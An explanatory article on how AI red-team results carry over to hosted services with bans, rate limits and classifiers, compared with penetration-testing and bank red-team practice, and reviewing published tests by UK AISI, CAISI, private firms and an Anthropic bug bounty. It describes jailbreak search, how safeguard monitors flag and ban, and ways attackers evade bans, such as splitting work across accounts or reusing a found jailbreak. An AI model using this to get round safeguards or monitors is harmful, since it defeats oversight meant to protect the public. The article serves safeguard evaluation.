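# How AI red-team results relate to attacks on live services with bans and rate limits

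## Which defences can a red-team account skip?

Most of the best-known AI models are hosted, which means they run on their developers' own computers and people use them over the internet, through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). The great majority of requests are harmless, but a few come from people who want help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Safeguards are the measures that stop users from getting such help: refusals trained into the model, classifiers that screen messages, monitoring, and action against accounts. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, guidance from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models, sorts safeguards by purpose. System safeguards keep people who already have access from drawing out harmful behaviour, access safeguards keep dangerous people from gaining access, and maintenance safeguards keep the other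 two effective over time.

To test whether safeguards hold, developers hire or invite a red team, a group of people or programs with permission to attack a system to find its weaknesses. A red team has to send many requests that look malicious, which would soon get an ordinary customer banned. Providers therefore often give red teams exempt accounts, which are test accounts they have agreed not to ban or restrict. Real attackers have no such agreement. How much this matters depends on which defences the exemption removes, which is easiest to see by following one harmful request through a service.

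### One request, from sign-up to ban

Someone who wants an AI service to write ransomware first needs an account. Sign-up may require only an email address, or it may involve a payment card, a phone number or an identity document. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that checks users through a service such as login.gov, the US government's sign-in system, to make it hard for a banned user to open a new account and to make the attempt look suspicious. Much of the benefit of an identity check comes after a ban, because without one the attacker may be able to register again within minutes.

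The account then has rate limits, which cap how many requests or how much text it can send in a given period. Providers use these limits partly to share out computing capacity, but the limits also slow down anyone trying hundreds of variations on a forbidden request. Wang, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety*, argue that a realistic attack on a hosted model should work within a limited number of queries, because the provider can patch the model or ban the user during the attack.

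Next the request reaches the model, which developers have trained to refuse harmful requests, so it will probably decline a plain request for ransomware. The attacker can respond with a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should prevent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an overview of practice among the large AI developers in the forum, notes that a model may refuse a direct request and still comply when the attacker rephrases it, breaks it into steps or sets it in a different context. Some jailbreaks work only once, for one request, but a universal jailbreak works across many different harmful requests with little or no change, so an attacker has to find it only once. Clymer and colleagues define the term more strictly, requiring that the method be automatic or trivial to apply and that the model's answers be the same as unrestricted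 access would provide.

A jailbreak that gets past the model's own refusal must also get past classifiers, separate programs that score requests and responses during the conversation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 describes a two-stage version for cyberattacks. A small probe reads the model's internal activations on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second language model, and the two results together determine whether to block it. On most of Anthropic's interfaces, a less capable model then takes over the request. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar system, in which a fast classifier identifies the topic and a slower reasoning model assesses whether the response is too dangerous to release. For some higher-risk uses, the system can also pause an answer partway through while a further check runs.

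When a safeguard judges a request or response suspicious, it records a flag. A flag may come with a block, or the conversation may continue. When Anthropic ran its model through 410 attempts at building software exploits, the safeguards for Fable 5 flagged 407 of them, after an average of 27 turns, so a good deal of work can be done before the flag. The figure doesn't show how many of the attempts would have led to a ban.

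Bans come from the last stage, which is slower and usually hidden from the user. OpenAI sends accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review and sometimes to a person. Human reviewers are slow and expensive, but the Frontier Model Forum considers them potentially harder to exploit than automated monitors, since they may be better at judging ambiguous cases. After review comes account enforcement, in which the provider warns, restricts, suspends or bans a user for a pattern of behaviour. In the scheme Clymer and colleagues sketch, repeated suspicious requests bring a temporary suspension, further ones bring a warning and then a ban, and in the worst cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. Real providers have more options, including stricter refusals for accounts they have come to distrust.

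### Judging a message and judging an account

Refusals and classifiers are message-level defences. They respond to the text of a request, the answer to it and, usually, the conversation so far. Account enforcement responds to how many flags an account has gathered over days or weeks and whether they form a pattern. Identity checks and rate limits are also account-level defences, since identity checks tie an account's history to a person and rate limits count its requests regardless of content.

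Long conversations are an intermediate case. Wang and colleagues distinguish trajectory monitoring, which classifies an entire dialogue or series of actions by an AI agent, from user monitoring, which looks for exploitative behaviour by a person. An attacker can leave an incriminating trajectory behind by opening a new conversation, but any flags on the account remain.

Message-level defences are easy to measure because a tester can send an input, record whether the attack worked and repeat the process thousands of times. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 264 harmful prompts in eleven categories, both in plain form and in forms altered by known jailbreak techniques. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% with the jailbreaks. Every trial was one prompt and one response in a "single, stateless interaction", so only the jailbreak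 differed between the two conditions. But the thousandth malicious prompt also met the same defences as the first, so the two percentages would be the same whether the provider had an excellent ban rule or none.

Tests of this sort usually produce an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, for which an attack works. The choice between attempts and requests can greatly change the number. Wang and colleagues give the example of a red team that makes one successful attempt, stops, and reports a 100% failure rate for the model. If the team had also tried 99 jailbreaks that did not work, it would have reported 1% for the same model. One remedy is to fix the attacker budget, meaning the attempts, time or money an attacker is assumed to have. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, the budget is *n* attempts, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help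 in all *n*. This describes a persistent attacker more accurately, but it assumes that the attacker gets to make all *n* attempts, which enforcement is meant to prevent on an ordinary account.

The two kinds of defence are not fully separate. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it has assessed as higher risk, and gives its monitors more context on those accounts. An attacker's early failures can therefore make the model itself harder to jailbreak later. If an exemption from bans also keeps a test account out of the higher-risk group, the tester faces a looser refusal boundary than a flagged attacker would, so even the message-level part of the result will not carry over exactly.

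Account-level defences can also miss misuse. A person can spread a project over several accounts so that none of them looks alarming. OpenAI includes this among the threats it plans for, which it describes as individually permissible steps combined across sessions, accounts and products. A single account may also have thousands of users behind it if a business has built an app on a provider's API. OpenAI lets such customers attach an identifier for each end user, so that it can act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

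How much a test misses by leaving out these defences depends on the harm. If a single response could be catastrophic, a ban afterwards comes too late, and the message-level result is most of what matters. Wang and colleagues point out that many harmful uses instead need a model's cooperation over many turns, and that if a small proportion of users sends a large share of the harmful requests, finding and banning those users can prevent a great deal of harm. OpenAI reasons similarly about biological weapons. It hypothesises that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, so it worries less about one response slipping past one layer and relies on "refusals, blocks, and bans" together to create friction. A test from an account exempt from bans covers the refusals and blocks but not the bans.

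### Three places to run a test

Red teams work in three main settings, and each leaves a different set of defences standing.

A sandboxed copy is a separate installation of the model, cut off from real customers, in which the testers or the developer choose what to switch on. They may want to test the model alone. OpenAI ran one set of jailbreak tests on GPT-6 Astra without its production safeguards and said the result measured only one layer of robustness. Testers may also want to know what the model could do if every safeguard failed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers two configurations of the same trained model, one with the full public safeguards and one with some of them relaxed, and notes which was used for each evaluation. The same attack can succeed on one configuration and fail on the other, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows which safeguards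 were on.

Testing on the live service from an exempt account is more realistic. Testers face the same classifiers as customers and may accumulate flags as anyone else would, but the provider does not act on those flags. At best, it records each point at which an ordinary account would have been banned. These testers sometimes also get inside information or feedback that ordinary users lack, which is called grey-box access. OpenAI gave outside red teams this kind of access by letting them see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them.

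A tester using an ordinary account on the live service faces all of its defences. A tester who is banned must find another account or stop. This setup comes closest to an attacker's position, but it is awkward to arrange because a provider's terms of service may forbid adversarial testing altogether. Maple and colleagues gave this restriction as one reason for leaving closed, hosted models out of their benchmark.

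| Defence | Sandboxed copy | Live service, exempt account | Live service, ordinary account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Absent | No obstacle, since the provider approved the account | Active |
| Rate limits | Testers' choice | Depends on the agreement | Active |
| Trained refusals | Active, unless testers use a version without them | Active | Active |
| Real-time classifiers | Only if the copy includes them | Normally active | Active |
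| Review of flagged accounts | Absent | May run, without consequences | Active |
| Warning, restriction, ban | Absent | Absent | Active |

How a test handles a block matters as much as where the test takes place. SC Media reported in *Mythos level Fable model released to public* that Anthropic's attack program had 400 turns in an automated red-teaming exercise and could "rewind" whenever a safeguard blocked it. The attack success rate was 5.4%, compared with 56.6% for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. These rates are useful for comparing the two models, but the 5.4% is a much weaker forecast for a member of the public, because a customer who backs up and tries again may still have the earlier flag on the account.

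### The 300th attempt

In a hypothetical case, a tester whose account is exempt from bans tries to get a hosted model to write a ransomware program. The first 299 attempts fail and the 300th works. According to the provider's logs, its rules would have closed an ordinary account after the 20th attempt.

The tester has found an input that passes both the refusals and the classifiers, and the provider ought to fix the weakness. The attack success rate is about 0.3% if counted by attempts (one in 300), but 100% if counted by harmful requests, because the tester pursued only one harmful request and eventually succeeded.

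An ordinary user with one account could not have done the same, because about 280 of the attempts came after that user would have lost the account. An attacker repeating the sequence would need fifteen accounts, with 20 attempts on each, and would succeed only on the last attempt of the fifteenth. Even that assumes that replacement accounts are easy to get and that the provider never links them.

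It would be equally unfounded to conclude that the ban rule makes the service safe. The tester had no reason to be discreet, but someone who feared a ban might space out the attempts, disguise them, or practise on a different model first, and so get more out of the 20 attempts. Another attacker might also get lucky and find a working input on the fifth try. Someone who gets the jailbreak from a friend or an online forum can use it in their first message from a clean account, so the 20-attempt limit hardly matters to them unless the job needs a long run of further help. The ban rule mostly makes it harder to search for a jailbreak, and does much less to prevent the first use of one that somebody else has found.

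The discussion above assumes that a provider can close an attacker's account. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machine, where no provider sees the requests, records flags or bans users. They can also retrain the model, and Wang and colleagues note that a few rounds of this are generally enough to break its safeguards. Some companies host models with public weights and can ban a customer who abuses them, but the customer can download the same model and continue. Bans are therefore relevant to interpreting red-team results only for hosted models whose weights stay with the provider.

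## How do penetration testers handle defences that would block them?

Companies that commission penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into their networks or websites) face much the same difficulty as AI providers, because many of these systems have defences that detect an attack and block the attacker. A web application firewall (WAF) rejects requests to a website that look malicious, and an intrusion prevention system (IPS) does a similar job for network traffic in general. If either one blocks the tester's internet address on the first morning, the client may pay for a two-week test and learn very little.

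When a defence would block a penetration tester, many clients switch it off for the tester or run the test twice. Large banks sometimes instead let the attack proceed without telling their defenders that it is a test.

### Agreeing the terms

Testers classify penetration tests by how much the client tells them. The Payment Card Industry (PCI) Security Standards Council, which writes security rules for businesses that handle payment cards, describes three types in its *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015). In a black-box test, the client provides no information beforehand. In a grey-box test it provides partial details of the network and applications, and in a white-box test it may provide full details. The Council's rules require a penetration test at least once a year and after any significant change to the system.

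The tests that businesses run under these rules are typically white-box or grey-box. The PCI Security Standards Council considers such tests more accurate and comprehensive, because a black-box tester may spend time and money finding out things the client already knows. In 2015 it wrote that black-box tests offered "very little in the way of value" for its purposes. Its revised *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2017) drops that judgement and warns only that a black-box test may need more time, money and resources to meet the requirements, but the Council still prefers well-informed testers.

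Penetration testers and their clients agree on which defences will stay active in the rules of engagement, the written agreement on what testers may do. This is separate from how much the tester knows about the system. A white-box tester with a full network diagram can still run into an active firewall, and a client can exempt a black-box tester from the firewall while telling them nothing else. The PCI Security Standards Council suggests that the agreement cover whether any security controls would detect or prevent the testing, and whether to disable or reconfigure them. It also suggests covering the hours of testing, the internet addresses the attacks will come from, how far the tester may exploit a flaw, and whether the client will act on what it learns while the test is still running. If the client repairs flaws during the test, later attacks target a different system from earlier ones.

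The tester and client also agree on success criteria, which determine when the test is over. The tester might have to view restricted data without meeting the expected controls, or take over a device that privileged staff use. The Council's list of possible criteria includes "no compromise of the target systems", so a test can finish properly without a break-in. That result is right-censored, meaning that it gives only a lower bound on the time needed to break in, because testing stopped before the attack succeeded. If a tester fails to get in within ten days, the client knows that this tester needed more than ten days, but not whether it would have taken eleven or three hundred.

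Ten days is realistic, since the Council expects tests to last days or weeks. It acknowledges that even a thorough test may miss things. A tester who finds a flaw in one part of an application may not have found every instance of it, so the client should look for the same mistake elsewhere. The Council refers readers to several guides for more detailed methods, including Special Publication 800-115 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It also suggests that every test report state the test's limitations, such as restricted hours or bandwidth, and mention any occasion on which a protection system blocked the tester's traffic.

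Some clients provide a separate copy of the system so that testing doesn't disrupt customers. The tester then has to check that the copy has the same controls as the original, and the client has to fix any flaws in the live system and repeat the tests there. The sandboxed copies of AI models described earlier also need to be checked for matching controls.

### Why the payment-card rules switch blocking off

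Section 4.1.7 of the Council's guidance says clients should configure protection systems so that they do not interfere with the test. The Council reasons that the test is meant to find out whether the services can be exploited, not whether the firewall or IPS can prevent an attack. Testing this way gives some assurance that the services will hold up if the protection system fails or an attacker gets around it. The wording is the same in the 2015 and 2017 versions.

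For the details, the PCI Security Standards Council points to its rules for vulnerability scans, which are simpler than penetration tests and look for weaknesses without exploiting them. *Vulnerability Scans & Approved Scanning Vendors* (2024) compares a scan to turning a doorknob to see whether the door is locked, while a penetration test is more like trying to pick the lock. Businesses with internet-facing payment systems may have to show a passing scan from an approved vendor at least every three months.

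Scanners send a lot of suspicious traffic, and protection systems often react to it. Coalfire's *Scan Interference* (2019), a scanning company's advice to clients, uses the term for cases where a protection system blocks, filters, drops or modifies the scanner's traffic. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Approved Scanning Vendors Program Guide* (2010) says that a vendor must fail a scan as "inconclusive" if it detects that an intrusion system has blocked or filtered it, so a merchant whose defences stop the scanner does not pass.

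The Council gives two reasons. The first is that flaws the scanner can't reach will stay uncorrected, and an attacker may exploit them if the intrusion system later changes or fails. The second is that an active protection system may respond differently to an automated scanner than to a targeted attack. A system that easily detects a scanner trying thousands of known weaknesses in a few minutes may miss someone who sends three carefully chosen requests, so blocking the scanner is poor evidence that it would block the attacker.

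The exemption lasts only for the scan and covers only the vendor's own addresses. The merchant should schedule the scan for an agreed window with full monitoring, set the intrusion system to "monitor and log, but not to act against" those addresses, and restore the normal settings as soon as the scan ends. The merchant can then check the logs to see whether the system detected the scan.

Version 4.0 of the Council's data security standard, as reproduced in Securitm's *Requirement 11.4*, advises testers to consider checking monitoring and detection as well, for example by confirming that logging works.

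### The argument over allowlisting

Allowlisting means setting a defence not to block a named tester's traffic. It doesn't give the tester access to any service that is closed to the public. Clients are still often reluctant to do it. *To Add Value to Your Penetration Testing, Allow List Source IPs*, by NetSPI, a company that sells penetration tests, lists the usual objections, including that the findings "won't accurately represent the risks" the client faces.

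NetSPI argues that removing the firewall makes up for a penetration tester's limited time. A tester has a few days or weeks, while an attacker has no deadline and can use public tools and documentation to learn how to get past the firewall.

This is sensible as a rough justification, but nobody has measured either side of the equation. A skilled attacker might need an afternoon or several months to get past a particular firewall, and the tester skips that work in either case. The equation also assumes that the attacker can eventually get past the firewall. Many can't, and the allowlisted test overstates what those attackers could do.

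Chadwick (2024), writing as a working tester in *Should you add a penetration tester to your allowlist?*, explains that attackers can go "low and slow", sending perhaps one request a minute to avoid notice, and can buy firewall bypasses on criminal markets that testers can't access. Chadwick describes a firewall configured to block an address for twenty-four hours after a single malicious request. A ten-day test from one address would then allow about ten malicious requests, when a tester may want to send thousands. Changing addresses repeatedly would get around the blocks, but it takes time to set up and leaves the client unable to tell the test from a real attack.

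The case against allowlisting is that it leaves the blocking defence untested. In one test without allowlisting, Chadwick found a flaw in a client's website that allowed SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. The client's firewall should have caught the attack, but it was still in its default configuration, with detection of SQL injection switched off, and Chadwick copied the entire database without causing a single alert. An allowlisted test would have found the flaw in the website but missed the one in the firewall, and the client would have gone on believing that it had a second layer of protection.

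Chadwick still recommends allowlisting in most cases. So does NetSPI, which adds that it gives clients more findings for their money. Both have a commercial interest in tests that produce plenty of findings. Cloudflare, a firewall provider, instead tells customers in its *Scans and penetration testing policy* to switch on its defences before a penetration test. They should enable all of its managed rules, block requests that its software scores as likely attacks, turn on the bot defences and set rate limits for important pages.

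Switching on all the firewall's protections tests the website and firewall together, as a member of the public would meet them, but it may overstate how well the firewall normally works. Cloudflare asks for one set of rules to run at "paranoia level" 4, the strictest of four. A business that finds this setting also blocks real customers may relax it after the test, and the results would then describe a defence it no longer has. Whether testers switch everything on or off, attackers may later face a different configuration.

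### Running the test twice

A client can also ask for tests both with and without the firewall. Sucuri, another firewall company, recommends testing first from an allowlisted address and listing the flaws. The tester then tries a small demonstration of each attack through the firewall. The site's developers should repair the code even where the firewall blocks the demonstration. Sucuri describes this as best practice, though perhaps "overkill" for most site owners, and says it is popular with some of its larger customers.

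The order of the two stages affects what the client learns. NetSPI suggests allowlisting the tester from the start, then removing the exemption near the end to see which findings still work, which is close to Sucuri's method. It also suggests the reverse order, in which the tester starts with the firewall active and gets an exemption only after failing to make progress. The second order will probably uncover fewer flaws, but it shows how far the tester got with the firewall active and how long it took to get stuck.

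Suppose an allowlisted tester finds twelve flaws in eight days, then spends two more days retrying them through the firewall, which blocks nine. The client has three flaws to fix immediately and nine that are less urgent as long as the firewall keeps working. The 75% block rate is hard to use as an estimate of the share of attacks the firewall stops.

The 75% figure is probably too high in one respect, because the tester retried each attack more or less as first written. With another week, they might have disguised some of the nine blocked attacks well enough to get through. The figure is too low in another respect, because the tester found all twelve flaws without the firewall in the way. Someone who had faced it from the first day might have had their address blocked before finding any of them. A retest measures how well a defence stops finished attacks, but it doesn't measure how much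 the defence hinders the search for them if the tester was exempt during that search.

Blocks can also be hard to recognise. Sucuri describes a test in which the firewall redirected the scanner to a page refusing access. The scanner could not follow the redirects, so the testers missed the block. Any attacker would have followed them and reached the page.

### Adjusting a severity score for a firewall

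Penetration testers have a standard way to record that a defence makes a flaw less dangerous. Most rate the flaws they find with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each one a base score from 0 to 10. The base score doesn't depend on where the flaw is. An analyst can adjust it for a particular organisation using environmental metrics, which replace the standard assumptions about the flaw with ones that fit the organisation's network.

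Chadwick's SQL injection flaw makes a convenient example, although Chadwick does not give a score for it. In version 3.1 of the system, the score for a flaw confined to one component is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place. The impact part reflects the damage, and the exploitability part reflects how easy the attack is:

- Impact = 6.42 × the total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability
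- Exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

An attacker who can read the whole database, but not alter it or take it offline, causes a loss of 0.56, so the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. Anyone on the internet can attempt the attack (0.85), which is simple (0.77) and requires no login (0.85) and no mistake by a user (0.85).

Now suppose the client has a properly configured firewall in front of the site. The analyst might judge that an attacker has to study the firewall and disguise the request, and so change the attack complexity from low to high. That changes its value from 0.77 to 0.44 and leaves the other values the same.

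| | Base score | Adjusted for the firewall |
|---|---|---|
| Attack complexity | 0.77 (low) | 0.44 (high) |
| Exploitability | 3.89 | 2.22 |
| Impact | 3.60 | 3.60 |
| Score, rounded up | 7.5 (high) | 5.9 (medium) |

The flaw drops from the "high" band to "medium". A single medium finding is still enough to fail a quarterly Council scan, though merchants may dispute the failure if they can show that other controls compensate for the flaw.

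The procedure has some advantages well beyond payment systems, because the unadjusted score stays on record and the analyst changes a named assumption that others can dispute. The PCI Security Standards Council asks testers who modify a standard score to document "a traceable set of reasoning" for doing so. But the assumption may be false, so the analyst should adjust the score only after the retest. In Chadwick's case, the firewall was not checking for SQL injection at all, so lowering the score to 5.9 because the client had a firewall would have been wrong.

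CVSS scores are also ratings of severity, not probabilities. A fall from 7.5 to 5.9, about a fifth, does not mean that attackers will succeed a fifth less often. Companies can use the scores to decide what to repair first, but they would need separate evidence to estimate how the firewall affects an attacker's chances.

### Attacks that the defenders are not told about

Financial regulators want to know how a bank would cope with a capable attacker, so they use threat-led tests, in which a red team imitates attackers likely to target that bank. The defences stay on because they are part of what regulators want to assess, and the people running them don't know about the test.

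Britain's version is CBEST. When the Bank of England launched it in 2014, the Bank's Andrew Gracie said it would use current intelligence about attackers in "live tests" to measure directly how well a firm could withstand attacks. The European Union has TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), which comes from the European Central Bank (ECB). *TIBER-EU Framework Explained*, a guide by the testing company DeepStrike, notes that these tests take place on the live production systems behind an institution's critical functions. Significant banks must undergo a threat-led test at least every three years, according to *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025), a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman.

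Unlike ordinary penetration tests, these exercises are kept secret from most of the bank's staff. The ECB's *TIBER-EU* page describes a small control team, the only people inside the bank who know about the test, which they manage with a team from the supervising authority. Everybody else responds as they would to a real intrusion, so if the security staff spot the red team and shut it out, that is a finding about the bank's defences. In an allowlisted test, both sides would consider the same block a nuisance and would have agreed to prevent it.

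The drawback is that the red team may get stuck. If it spends weeks failing to get into the network, the bank learns about its outer defences but not what lies behind them. The control team can then provide a leg-up, such as an employee's login, to let the red team continue from a point it has not reached by itself.

The ECB's *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Plan Guidance* (2025) requires the red team to describe each expected attack path in detail before the attack begins. The plan must include any leg-ups, or forms of help, that the control team might provide, the deadlines for providing them and how the testers might use them. It also divides the schedule into three phases, covering entry to the bank's systems, movement through them to the target, and withdrawal. A reader who knows which leg-ups the team used can work out which phases it completed without help.

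Suppose a red team fails to get in for six weeks, is then given an employee's login, and reaches the payment system two weeks later. The test has shown that someone with a login can reach the payment system in two weeks, but not that an outsider could do it in eight, because the outsider might never have obtained a login. A report that gave only the final outcome would omit the initial failure and wrongly imply that the team reached the payment system without help.

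Some tests deliberately start inside the network. The Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* (2024) recommends simulating highly privileged internal attackers, such as malicious insiders, to test the controls within the network, where defences may be less concentrated than at the edge. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Purple Teaming Guidance* (2025) covers exercises in which attackers and defenders work together, including a limited form during the testing phase. Once the defenders have joined in, the rest of the test can't show whether they would have noticed the attack.

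Even the most realistic of these tests is a small sample. A commentator quoted in Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences* called CBEST exercises "limited point in time assessments", but said that thirteen of them had identified 469 successful tactics, or about 36 each. Those tactics worked against real firms, so they are much better evidence that an attack will get past live defences than a finding from an allowlisted test, though the count doesn't measure how often a real attacker would succeed.

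### From blocked addresses to banned accounts

The two-stage test also suits AI providers well, because their real-time classifiers do roughly the job of a web application firewall. A red team can look for jailbreaks on a copy without classifiers, then try each one unchanged with them on to see which ones the classifiers stop.

The practice of logging without acting also carries over to AI red-teaming, since the provider can log each point at which an exempt account would otherwise have been banned. If human reviewers decide on bans, the provider could also borrow from threat-led testing and have a small control team keep the red team's identity from them, so that they judge the account as they would any other. Inside feedback from the provider is a leg-up, and its effect on the result depends on when the testers received it and how they used it.

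Bans are harder to fit into this scheme. A firewall usually blocks a request immediately, and if it also blocks the sender, it does so by internet address. Sucuri's firewall bans an address that collects too many refusals in a short period. The strict firewall that Chadwick met blocked an address after a single bad request and lifted the block after a day. An attacker can get around these blocks by waiting or moving to another address. An AI ban may follow days of behaviour and attach to an identity, so changing addresses does not help much, and waiting a day may not either.

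The delay also undermines the retest. An active firewall can block a finished attack as soon as a tester sends it, but when a red team sends a finished jailbreak from a new, ordinary account, the enforcement system has no account history to assess. The provider may then conclude that bans make no difference. As with the tester who succeeded on the 300th attempt, the ban would have come during the search, which the retest leaves out. To include it, the red team would have to run the whole search from an ordinary account until it succeeded or lost the account.

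Penetration tests and AI red-teaming also differ in purpose. The payment-card rules can set the firewall aside because the test is meant to produce a list of repairs, and a flaw in a website needs repairing whether or not a firewall protects it. AI developers also use red-team findings to repair weaknesses in their models. But when they or their regulators use the same findings to judge how likely a criminal is to get dangerous help from the live service, they need to account for bans, which affect that likelihood.

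## What do published AI red-team reports say about their test conditions?

To correct a red-team result for bans, a reader needs to know whether the provider could have banned the testers, what the rate limits were, what inside information the testers had, how long they worked and what they counted as a success. AI companies publish some of this in blog posts, research papers and system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models), but rarely all of it for one test.

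### UK AISI's tests of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the clearest description of test conditions. The post covers OpenAI's work with two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In May 2025, UK AISI started looking for universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's safeguards on biological misuse. It tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user, and the model GPT-5, and continued through their releases in July and August.

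OpenAI gave the testers far more than a customer gets:

- prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public
- "helpful-only" versions of the models, with some guardrails removed
- OpenAI's internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse
- the written reasoning of the monitors, the models that check conversations for misuse
- test set-ups with particular safeguards or enforcement measures switched off

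The measures that OpenAI switched off included the system that bans accounts.

This access saves a tester time. A helpful-only model rarely refuses, so when something blocks the conversation, it is probably a monitor, and the tester can study the monitor separately from the model. The internal guidance shows what OpenAI does and doesn't allow. The monitors' reasoning is perhaps the most useful, because it shows why a message failed, while an ordinary attacker sees only the refusal and has to guess why. OpenAI acknowledges that real attackers would not have these advantages, and that some of the failures UK AISI found would be much harder for malicious users to find.

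OpenAI also changed the target during the test. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again, with the two teams meeting about once a week. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing its products and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies or by retraining its classifiers. It also tested and improved its monitors against a set of universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had found partly by hand and partly with automated attacks.

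Some of the findings were configuration flaws that let malicious content into or out of the system without triggering moderation. Switching off bans probably made little difference to how serious these flaws were, because an account exploiting them would collect no flags that could lead to a ban. An attacker who found the same flaw from an ordinary account could have kept using it.

Bans matter much more for the attacks that UK AISI found later. OpenAI reports that, in UK AISI's view, the full set of safeguards became substantially stronger over the summer. Towards the end, finding a universal attack that evaded all of them required sophisticated techniques and triggered "a large number of moderation flags during their development". OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably flag anyone trying to develop such an attack, which would eventually lead to a ban.

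The testers observed the flags, but the ban is an inference because the ban system was off. The inference is reasonable, but OpenAI does not publish the figures needed to check it. The post omits the number of flags, the ban threshold and how quickly the flags built up.

The effect of a ban depends on how quickly the attacker triggers flags. Suppose that developing an attack takes 200 flags, that OpenAI bans accounts after 30, and that a review takes two days. If the flags arrive evenly over three weeks, the attacker loses the account within the first week, with most of the work still to do. If an automated program triggers all 200 in an afternoon, the attacker may have a finished jailbreak before anyone reviews the account. A log of when an ordinary account would have been banned would show which scenario was closer to UK AISI's experience.

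Most attackers would not see the monitors' reasoning, so they would need more attempts and collect more flags than UK AISI did, though spreading the work over several accounts would leave fewer flags on each. OpenAI's conclusion is most convincing for a person who develops an attack from scratch on one account.

OpenAI does not say how many hours UK AISI worked. It mentions more than 5,000 hours of testing in three other campaigns on its biological safeguards, but those hours can't be combined with UK AISI's result because the testers and conditions may have differed.

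The same post covers a test in which a ban would matter much less. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent and then attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that could let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where that user had logged in. The flaws looked useless at first because of other protections, but CAISI combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, and the complete attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The attack works through the session of another customer, the victim, so banning the attacker's account would give little protection. The success rate therefore needs almost no correction for bans, though it may need correcting for other factors, such as how easily an attacker could reach a victim.

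### Four private firms and GPT-6 Astra

A year later, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra described jailbreak tests by four private red-teaming organisations. They had tested OpenAI's earlier models, so they already knew its policies and how it judges an attack. They combined human testers with automated methods and worked through a testing API, with the feedback on blocks mentioned earlier. OpenAI asked for complete records of their attacks so that it could reproduce the findings.

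None of the four firms found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI first looks at how much forbidden behaviour a jailbreak unlocks. If it unlocks some, OpenAI measures how much worse the model performs under the jailbreak, since an attack that confuses the model may produce forbidden answers that are of little use. For cybersecurity, this involves ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in web browsers. OpenAI tests a candidate jailbreak on a small part of the benchmark and, if the jailbreak looks promising, on all of it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench in OpenAI's capability tests, so the benchmark can show even a large drop in performance under a jailbreak.

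The firms may therefore have found weaker jailbreaks that did not qualify. OpenAI's own red team, which could read the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, did find new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and OpenAI then added mitigations. The difference may be due to this inside information or to greater effort. One measured part of OpenAI's automated testing used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or roughly 23 years. That figure excludes the computing used to run the attacking models.

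Tests of Astra gave several success rates, which don't conflict because the tests used different requests, safeguards and definitions of success. On a fixed set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, the model without its production safeguards refused 91.5%, so 8.5% worked. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a version with safeguards, which refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse. About 17% therefore got through, although SecureBio had noted when testing an earlier model that the answers that get through vary in how risky they are. The four firms reported no qualifying jailbreaks.

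In its section on the four firms, OpenAI does not state whether their accounts could lose access, what rate limits applied or how many hours the firms worked. The firms were probably exempt from bans, because OpenAI calls them trusted testers with heightened access, and a team that set off the monitors all day would soon be banned under ordinary enforcement. But this is a guess, whereas OpenAI explicitly stated that bans were off for UK AISI.

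It is also unclear whether repeated flags moved the firms' accounts into the high-risk group, for which Astra refuses a wider range of requests. The number of hours is missing too, so the result is a lower bound with no figure attached.

### Anthropic's bug bounty

Anthropic has published much more about testers' effort. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug bounty, an offer to pay outsiders who find flaws, for a prototype safeguard made of two classifiers. One screened what the user sent, and the other checked the model's answer as the model wrote it. Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic adds in its own summary that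 183 people actively took part over two months.

Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours participants spent red-teaming from usage logs, which they calibrated against participants' own reports. Their central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, so the "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's summary is close to the bottom of the range. The central estimate averages about 26 hours per active participant, though some probably did far more than others. A determined attacker with several months available could work much longer than that.

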